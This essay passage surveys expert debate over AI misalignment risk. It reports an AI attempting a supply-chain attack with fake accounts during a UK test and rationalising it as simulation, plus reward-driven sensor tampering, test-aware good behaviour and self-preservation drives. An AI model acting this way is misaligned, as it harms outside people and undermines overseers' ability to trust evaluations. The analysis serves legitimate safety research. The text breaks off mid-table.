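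Byrnes also thinks the comparison with children gives parents too much credit. In his view, most people become kind mainly because evolution gave them drives to care about others and fit in, and he compares crediting parents for this to crediting them for their children's four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the decency of most adults is weak evidence that crude training works well and stronger evidence that it helps to start with the right drives, which nobody knows how to write down for a machine.

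Byrnes conceded that if developers trained future AI in much the same way as the language models of 2023, he would find many of Belrose and Pope's optimistic claims plausible, though he also found the pessimistic ones plausible. He expected the most powerful AI to be different. A brain changes as it thinks, so a brain-like AI that read the newspaper would then differ slightly from the system researchers had tested the day before. People can also keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He asked Belrose and Pope to agree in advance to disavow their essay if the most powerful AI turned out to need a meaningfully different kind of training.

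Belrose refused, replying that their arguments apply to almost any AI that developers align by optimizing its network directly. She thought that even developers who could only write prompts would be better off than parents, because they could run many controlled experiments.

Developments since then have partly favored Byrnes. In 2023 he could describe a language model as a text predictor that got its inclinations mostly from human writing, with some fine-tuning afterward. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and picks up whatever habits score well, rather than the human habits it would pick up by imitation. This weakens the argument that models absorb human values from text, but not the argument about direct optimization, since reinforcement learning also adjusts the network's parameters.

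Byrnes has another reason to reject the 1 percent estimate. He thinks a catastrophe is likely even if alignment has an easy technical solution, because somebody will fail to use it. In his view, some people will want an AI that pursues an ambitious goal by any means, some will think it wrong to build only obedient machines, and a few will leave the solution out just to see what happens. But a badly built AI would have to defeat everyone else, including people with well-behaved AIs. Byrnes admits that the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defense, and that reasonable people can disagree about that.

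### Weak goals and small errors

In 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed gaps in the case for worrying about AI. Her list is unusually easy to check because she described what the world might look like if each gap turned out to matter.

The main gap concerns what it means to have a goal. Grace imagines a range of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on and off, and a better one also opens the windows. The machine at the far end takes every worthwhile opportunity to hold that temperature, so it upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire. Only machines near that end have a reason to control everything, so instrumental convergence is a much smaller problem for the others. Grace doubts that companies will want to go that far, because employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's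 success in ways nobody foresaw.

If this gap mattered, she wrote, AI systems would make plans and forecasts for businesses but rarely do anything shocking. Most customers might want systems like the GPT and DALL-E models of 2022, which turned an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world, and people using such tools might do most advanced science. Instead, companies now sell agents that work toward an outcome for hours or days, and agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But nobody has seen an AI start a mining empire to finish a household task. Today's agents are somewhere in the middle of Grace's range, closer to the dangerous end than the systems she was writing about.

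Grace also doubts that a small error in an AI's values would be fatal. People's values differ too, and society copes, partly because most people with bad values benefit from behaving well. The question is therefore whether an AI's values will be close enough to ours. In 2009 Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, since a future designed without regard for boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that people make mistakes like leaving out boredom when they write down values from memory, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. She argued that an AI that learns from examples makes smaller mistakes, pointing out that the faces AI could generate in 2022 nearly always had noses.

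This seems right about the old worry, since AI systems now have detailed knowledge of human values that nobody had to write down. But Grace herself noted an important exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share its developers' values until they release it. Its real values could be almost anything.

The remaining gaps she identifies concern power. She argues that humans dominate the planet mostly because they share and accumulate knowledge. A lone genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, and the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. She concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than any human would be no match for human society. The argument works best for a single AI and is less reassuring when one company can run thousands of copies that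 share what they learn.

### When a small error is fatal

The alignment researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied to Grace that small errors are harmless only if they are small everywhere. Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of an outcome *s*, and *V*(*s*) the value the AI assigns to it. Suppose the two never differ by more than *ε*. If the best outcome is *a* and the AI chooses *b*, then

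*U*(*b*) ≥ *V*(*b*) − *ε* ≥ *V*(*a*) − *ε* ≥ *U*(*a*) − 2*ε*.

The middle step holds because the AI chose *b* and so must value it at least as highly as *a*. The AI's choice is therefore at most 2*ε* worse than the best one, and in this sense Grace is correct.

Jenner and Treutlein worry about an AI whose values are right in ordinary cases but badly wrong in a few others. Their main example is an AI that tampers with sensors so that people think all is well. People reward what looks good to them, and successful tampering makes the situation look very good. The table gives invented numbers for a case where a machine has a fault.

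| What the AI does | True value | Value the AI learned |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fault alone | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs it | 10 | 10 |
| Tampers with the sensors so that the fault seems repaired | −100 | 11 |

Suppose testers compare the two sets of values on 1,000 outcomes and find that they match on all but tampering, where they differ by 111. The average error is 111 divided by 1,000, or about 0.1, which looks excellent. But an AI that picks the outcome it values most will tamper with the sensors. Tests of typical cases measure the average error, but a capable AI searches through all the cases and may choose the one with the largest error.

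Jenner and Treutlein think the same problem undermines the comparison with faces. An AI generates a face by producing another example of something that appears many times in its training data. To do better than any human has, it must instead search for whatever scores highest. When people search for the image that a face-recognition program scores as most face-like, the result is not a face.

They also avoid Grace's question about how strongly an AI pursues its goals. They argue that a system that reliably achieves something humanity has never managed must have found a new way to do it, whatever happens inside the system. They expect many of these new ways to involve gaining resources or manipulating people. They also say competition will push developers toward harder tasks, since an election is harder to win when the other side also has an AI that is good at placing advertisements.

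But difficulty alone does not make a task dangerous. Mathematicians had failed for generations to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but the new approach consisted of steps in a proof. Elections and markets are different because an AI can succeed there only by affecting people. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledged that their view of how hard a task must be before it becomes dangerous was based on intuition rather than calculation.

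Jenner and Treutlein had argued in their reply that developers will keep building more capable AI until some system can overpower humanity. A commenter objected that the capability needed to do that also rises as people get better at controlling AI and use some AIs to watch others. A modern soldier could defeat far more people than a medieval one, yet no soldier can take over the world, because other soldiers have modern weapons too. The commenter thought the crux was whether AIs would conspire with one another. Jenner and Treutlein's side agreed that the reply had not addressed this well, but said people might also lose control gradually, if they owned the whole economy on paper but found it increasingly hard to get what they wanted.

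### The quarrel over the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training with natural selection. Selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who use contraception. The book concludes that developers may get the behavior they reward without the motives they hoped for, and that the difference will show once an AI has options it never had in training.

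Critics inside the field have attacked this comparison. Paul Christiano had earlier argued that animal breeding is a better analogy, because developers, unlike nature, choose what to select for. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, it might fail only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities". One critic of the book pointed out that Christiano's argument, if right, undermines a whole chapter.

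Christiano's comparison to dog breeding is better for today's AI, since developers reject models whose behavior they dislike. But breeders can judge a dog's temperament because the dog does not know what they are looking for. Christiano also expects this kind of selection to fail eventually. His argument is encouraging mainly for those who would use trustworthy AIs to help train and check slightly more capable successors.

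Another critic agreed that superintelligence is terrifying but drew some hope from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns. A model trained to be helpful may just become helpful, because a hidden motive would make it more complicated. A defender of the book's outlook replied that this tendency is real and offers "marginal hope", but thought it too weak to rely on. The tendency could also lead a model to learn "do whatever scores well", since that is a simple pattern too.

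Many of these critics are alarmed too. One reviewer found the book far too confident but still urged readers to look for jobs in alignment. Another writer welcomed that appeal but published a long rebuttal of the review's reasoning, and the reviewer corrected some of the errors. Both wanted the world to do much more to prevent a catastrophe. They disagreed about whether catastrophe is nearly certain or just likely enough to justify a career spent trying to prevent it.

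Yudkowsky and Soares can answer reports of good behavior in today's models by saying that alignment has to work on the first AI able to overpower humanity, because nobody will get a second try. Success with weaker systems might not carry over. This is a serious point, but it also means that hardly any evidence from weaker systems could count against their book. Such evidence can still show whether the problems the book describes are real.

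### What Mythos 5 did in a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

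In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted such code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

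The excuse in the model's written reasoning was that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in simulated copies of the original test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found that the model often reached this conclusion on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the attack rate.

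If a sincere mistake had caused the attacks, the information from the testers should have reduced them. The excuse therefore looks like a rationalization, although a model that suspects a trick might disbelieve what the testers tell it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

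These results bear on Belrose and Pope's claim that models absorb human values from text. Mythos 5 could evidently recognize that an attack would hurt someone, so it had learned the relevant value at least as knowledge, but it attacked anyway. Jenner and Treutlein had predicted this kind of gap between knowledge and behavior, writing that an AI might know perfectly well that it was not doing what people wanted.

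Some evidence also supports the optimists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been led to believe they had no internet access, so their assumption that everything was simulated was more reasonable than in the British test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless and prone to biased reasoning compared with its other models, but that biased reasoning had declined across its released models over time. It thought updated training had probably caused the decline. Belrose and Pope would expect this pattern, in which developers notice a fault and reduce it through training.

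Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and found none of similar severity. This is weak evidence that misbehavior is rare, because the search looked for signs of internet access, and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone outside. In the British test, where it had the chance, it misbehaved in about a fifth of the runs. The search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

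Newer Claude models attacked less when UK AISI ran the scenario on them, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary may be more willing to attack them, as Mythos 5 apparently was, while one that thinks someone is grading its conduct has a reason to behave. We can't tell from a model's mention of a test which of these thoughts influenced it.

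### Safe because weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July 2026. It argues that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". The supporting evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, a review of the training process, and tests of the models. Anthropic considers each kind of evidence weaker than the overall conclusion, so the argument depends on the different kinds being fairly independent. If a model can recognize tests, several kinds of evidence could mislead in the same way. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of the report, along with the possibility that a model's behavior changes suddenly as developers scale it up.

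Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had argued, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

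The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but asked for no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement. In the table, where all the numbers are invented, the risk of catastrophe is the product of three probabilities: that a model is misaligned, that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and that the safeguards fail.

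| Situation | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, alignment is easy | 2% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| Weak AI, alignment is hard | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Strong AI, alignment is easy | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Strong AI, alignment is hard | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

Almost anyone would call both of the first two risks low. Accurately finding that today's risk is low therefore provides very little evidence about whether alignment is easy, although the difficulty of alignment makes a large difference once AI is strong.

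Capability is also changing faster than any other part of the calculation. In November, with much better access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

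METR's doubts about monitoring are also relevant to whether other controls would work if alignment failed, a question on which the AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. Better monitoring might still be enough for the models of the next year or two, but METR did not think monitoring was the main reason the models of July 2026 were safe.

### What would tell the two views apart

The average rate of misbehavior can't distinguish a well-aligned model from one that behaves well when it suspects a test. Suppose a new model shows signs of suspecting a test in 80 of 100 runs and attacks in 5 of the 100. If suspicion makes no difference, about 4 of the attacks should come from those 80 runs and 1 from the other 20. If suspicion restrains the model completely, all 5 attacks will come from the other 20, a rate of 25 percent. Testers should report the two groups separately and try to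 make tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary work. Even then, a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

Another useful experiment is to hide known faults in some models and see whether testers can find them without being told which models are faulty. This helps show how likely a model that passes is to be faulty anyway. Suppose 20 percent of models have a serious hidden fault, and testers never raise a false alarm. If they catch 90 percent of the faulty models, a model that passes has a 2.4 percent chance of being faulty. If they catch only 30 percent, perhaps because the models recognize the tests, the chance is still about 15 percent. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, so the results may overstate how well the tests work.

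Developers also need tests they have not used to improve the model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. She adds that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists with no stake in a company can judge it.

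If Belrose and Pope are right, models should behave better as developers improve their training, even on unfamiliar tasks and when the models have good evidence that nobody is checking. Further training should remove hidden faults rather than change their form. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, good behavior should spread through tested situations while bad behavior persists elsewhere, and the gap should widen as models get better at distinguishing tested situations from untested ones. The evidence from 2026 fits parts of both predictions. Biased reasoning declined with better training, but the newer models that attacked less also recognized the test more often.

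Pessimists should say in advance which results would reassure them, because someone who treats every failure as proof of misalignment and every success as proof of concealment can't learn anything from a test. The problem for optimists is that nobody can safely test the case that matters most, an AI that could take over and knows it. They have to infer what such an AI would do from weaker models, which may have behaved well only because that was their best option.

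## Did the replies change the minds of experts?

Experts who gave up an objection because of a written reply to it are hard to find, though such a case would be the clearest proof that replies can persuade experts. Several well-known people have described how they became more worried about AI, but they mostly credit something other than a reply.

### What moved Bengio

Bengio once held some of the objections he later answered. When a doubter in his FAQ asks who could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, Bengio answers that he "used to think exactly like this".

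In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls evaluating a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood its argument about the danger of misaligned goals, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He was glad that other people studied safety and continued his own work.

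ChatGPT changed Bengio's estimate of the timing. He first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method for giving neural networks that ability, so he could see how the remaining gap might close. He read more about AI safety only after this, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

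The arguments mattered to him, but only after the technology had made them seem urgent. His main objection had been that dangerous AI was far off, and a working system was better evidence against that than any essay.

Bengio also gives an emotional explanation. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he says he did not take the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He credits "love, not fear" for the change.

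Bengio argues that researchers find it painful to suspect that their life's work could be destructive, so they look for comforting arguments. Thinking of his grandchild may have helped him overcome this bias, though it isn't evidence about AI. A skeptic could reply that love for a child can distort judgment as easily as pride in a career, by making someone exaggerate a danger. Bengio admits that biases probably still affect his thinking.

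Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had since become more optimistic, because he now sees a possible technical solution in his own research. The optimists' essays seem to have had little influence on this change, just as the pessimists' essays seem to have had little influence on his earlier one.

### Karnofsky and the tool argument

Holden Karnofsky is a better test case because he published his objections and received long written replies. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the organization now called MIRI.

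His best-known objection was that the Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both kinds of program start by calculating which action would do most to achieve a given result. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It scores the possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the user the best one, and nothing in that task calls for tricking anyone into taking it.

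Karnofsky thought developers could usually choose the tool version, and that AGI would be far safer as a tool. He complained that the Institute seemed to assume AGI would be an agent, and wanted to give it carefully designed values. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent at more than 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety.

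Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's criticisms and generally agreed that they were either correct or had no clear written answer yet. He and Yudkowsky then published replies. Karnofsky thanked them but stood by most of his criticisms.

Four years later, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from skeptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. By then he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which makes large charitable grants. In his longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he says he changed his mind most about how to interpret the silence of AI experts. He had assumed that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

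Karnofsky began to doubt that there were hidden counterarguments after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular reasons for dismissing it. Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it received a great deal of praise, Russell agreed that the problem was real, and the published criticisms did not seem compelling. No AI researcher made the tool argument. Reports from a safety conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

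Karnofsky thought Bostrom's message was very similar to the Institute's, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. The Institute's case had not persuaded him in 2012, but much the same case persuaded him a few years later, mainly because he had watched how other people responded to it.

He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning made agents seem easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it seem harder to tell how a program reaches its conclusions. Both points bear on his objection, but he credits them to what he learned about machine learning and the excitement around it, and barely mentions the 2012 replies.

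Karnofsky reasonably treated experts' reactions as evidence, but this method can mislead a whole community. If he became concerned partly because Russell was, and someone else became concerned because both of them were, the three endorsements would be little more evidence than Russell's alone. Silence is also ambiguous, since AI researchers may have found the tool argument too obvious to mention.

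He also changed his mind less than it sounds. In 2010 he had already written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. His view changed most on whether it deserved funding.

AI companies now sell agents, which fits Karnofsky's later fear that agents would be easier to build than tools. But he never gave up on tools entirely, and Bengio's proposed Scientist AI closely resembles the tool AI Karnofsky described in 2012.

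### Schmidt changed his mind about something else

In March 2016 Eric Schmidt dismissed fears about computers running amok as the stuff of movies, according to Roberts (2016), in *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*. He was a little more careful in June, when Schmidt and Thrun (2016), in *Let’s Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration" and pointed to Google's research on how people can interrupt an AI system. They still thought their excitement about what AI could do far outweighed the hypothetical long-term concerns.

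The next year Schmidt told a security conference that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. Hackett (2017) explains in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt* that he had initially doubted the technology and had since seen how important it was to Google and the economy. He was not admitting that he had underestimated the danger, though the remark can sound that way out of context.

Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Schmidt called his concern "existential" and was impressed by how fast AI had recently developed. That speed is the only hint of why he was alarmed. He defined an existential risk as a great many people harmed or killed, which includes outcomes much less severe than extinction or a permanent loss of control.

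His examples were an AI that finds unknown flaws in software and one that discovers new kinds of biology. He worried that "evil people" would misuse such systems, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society's publication. He was still talking mainly about misuse in February 2025, when AI News (2025) reported his warning about extremists and states such as North Korea, Iran and Russia.

Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would notice a rogue AI and turn off the computers. His later warnings about misuse don't show that anyone's reply changed his mind, because terrorists can use an AI to design a virus even if the AI never resists being switched off.

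### Why LeCun has not moved

LeCun took part in the 2019 exchange with Russell and Bengio and has seen the same progress in AI since, but he remains unpersuaded. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him calling fear of extinction "extremely destructive" and saying that it has left some high school students depressed.

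His main reason is technical. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports him saying that language models are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but won't lead to human-level intelligence. This explains much of why ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind and not his. Bengio saw it as a sign that human-level AI might be only a few years away, but someone who thinks language models won't lead there can see them improve without expecting it any sooner.

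LeCun gave a fuller account in Seoul on October 12, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI taking over the world is science fiction, that today's systems aren't smart enough to control humanity, and that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He sees no way for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly, because AI improves gradually in many fields.

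He also said that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. The exception for software is large because software is where AI could most directly speed up AI research, and that possible speed-up is one of the main reasons others doubt that progress will stay gradual.

He blames the year's incidents with rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies test AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). This is part of the explanation, because a better sandbox would have kept the agents in. It doesn't explain why an agent looked for a way out, or why Mythos 5 attacked real people in the British test, where the testers had deliberately left internet access on.

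LeCun's plans may eventually test his confidence. In 2019 he thought the debate was empty because nobody had a design for a machine that could find new ways to pursue a goal. His company, AMI Labs, is now working on a new type of AI, and in Seoul he said that future robots must be able to do tasks they haven't been trained to do.

His successors at Meta, where he used to be chief AI scientist, are less relaxed. In November 2026, after Anthropic's Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Wang was responding to the proof, and his warning counts as a change of mind only if he had previously thought otherwise.

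Marcus also remains unconvinced about extinction, although he is far more worried than LeCun about the harm AI does today. In September 2026 Marcus defended Coxon against false attacks on his character and credited him with revealing what people inside the leading companies think. But Marcus told readers not to worry about humanity disappearing within five years.

### Conversations with a hundred researchers

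Famous people who publicly explain why they changed their minds are unlikely to be typical. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk, and asked for their reactions. In an interview, people can raise their own objections, which a list of common ones might omit. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey, reports that in Gates's work, machine learning researchers preferred technical texts by other machine learning researchers to philosophical ones.

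Gates contacted the researchers again about half a year later. Roughly half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15 percent said it had led them to do something new in their work. ChatGPT had not been released yet, so it cannot account for these changes.

The result is more encouraging for safety researchers than most of the evidence on persuasion, but it is weak. The interviewed researchers judged the effect on themselves, and some may have wanted to please an interviewer who cared about the subject. Some who reported a "lasting effect" might have gained a clearer idea of why they think the arguments fail. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have changed their views anyway.

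### Field's survey

Field tried to measure persuasion with an experiment. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. To find out what skeptics believe, he had a language model extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the most common into nine statements. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after reading a short text.

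The table shows the ratings before the reading. The last three columns give the average for each group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
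| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
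| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hardly differed on whether advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they differed greatly on whether people could turn such AIs off anyway. If that pattern is typical, many skeptics already accept that a machine might resist a shutdown, and it would be more useful for replies to explain why it might succeed than why it might resist. However, the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship program in which Field ran the study.

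Each of Field's two camps is a set of beliefs that tend to go together. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to be concerned.

These clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Since 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought people overstate those risks, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because someone can take a danger seriously and still think the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

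### What the reading did

Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an excerpt from Russell that summarizes the fear of misalignment;
- an excerpt from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which is mostly about other technologies;
- an excerpt from "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which describes a dramatic near future;
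- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

After reading, participants were slightly less likely to think the risks are overstated and slightly more likely to think researchers should be concerned. Neither change was statistically significant, and the baseline article had much the same effect as the others. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but it did not clearly change their beliefs more than the other texts did.

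Field suggests that people hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If people's changes in rating had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is a guess, the average changes in two groups of 22 would have to differ by nearly half a point to be statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction moved the public by about a quarter of a point, and Field's experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

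A survey that ends a few minutes after the reading cannot detect a delayed effect. If Bengio had filled in such a questionnaire just after reading Russell's book, he might have rated the argument as convincing and left his other answers unchanged. Yet the book may have influenced how he interpreted ChatGPT three years later.

### Does ignorance explain skepticism?

The summary of Field's paper says only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little about it.

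People who knew such terms worried more. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", the supervision of AIs more capable than their supervisors. Only 15 percent of those familiar with it thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

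Field infers that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the link between familiarity and concern does not show that reading causes concern, so it does not show that safety writers mainly need more readers. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may come first. A third factor could also produce both. For example, people who take jobs in AI safety learn the vocabulary at work, and they probably took the jobs because they were worried.

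A few safety researchers in a small sample could produce the whole pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey includes 10 safety researchers, who all know the term "instrumental convergence", and that only 1 of them thinks future AIs will be tools. Of 100 other experts, 15 know the term, and 40 percent think AIs will be tools whether they know it or not. The results would then look like this:

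| | Think future AIs will be tools | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the term | 1 + 6 | 25 | 28% |
| Don't know it | 34 | 85 | 40% |

These shares are almost the same as Field's, although knowing the term makes no difference to anyone outside the safety field. Field reports averages for each profession, but comparing people who do and don't know the term within the same profession would be a better check.

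The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23. Squaring this gives 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Half of the respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, though most of them barely knew the name of the theory that predicts this. A skeptic could also accuse the most worried participants of ignorance in return, because they knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

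The survey's best evidence on whether reading causes concern comes from its experiment, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. The experiment found no clear effect.

### Forecasters who argued for months

Having people read an excerpt for five minutes is a weak test of an argument. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasion. Its tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, argued in mixed teams, and then read another team's reasoning.

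The superforecasters and AI experts hardly converged after months of discussion. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2 and 12 percent.

The Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in 2023 and published the results in March 2024. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them work together for about eight weeks. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group moved toward the other by a fifth of its starting figure, but they remained almost as far apart as before.

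Misunderstanding alone did not explain the experts' disagreement. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 percentage point.

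An example with invented numbers shows how such an important discovery could do so little. Suppose the concerned group puts the chance that an evaluator will find such an AI by 2030 at 60 percent, and the skeptics put it at 20 percent.

| | Concerned group's risk estimate | Skeptics' risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
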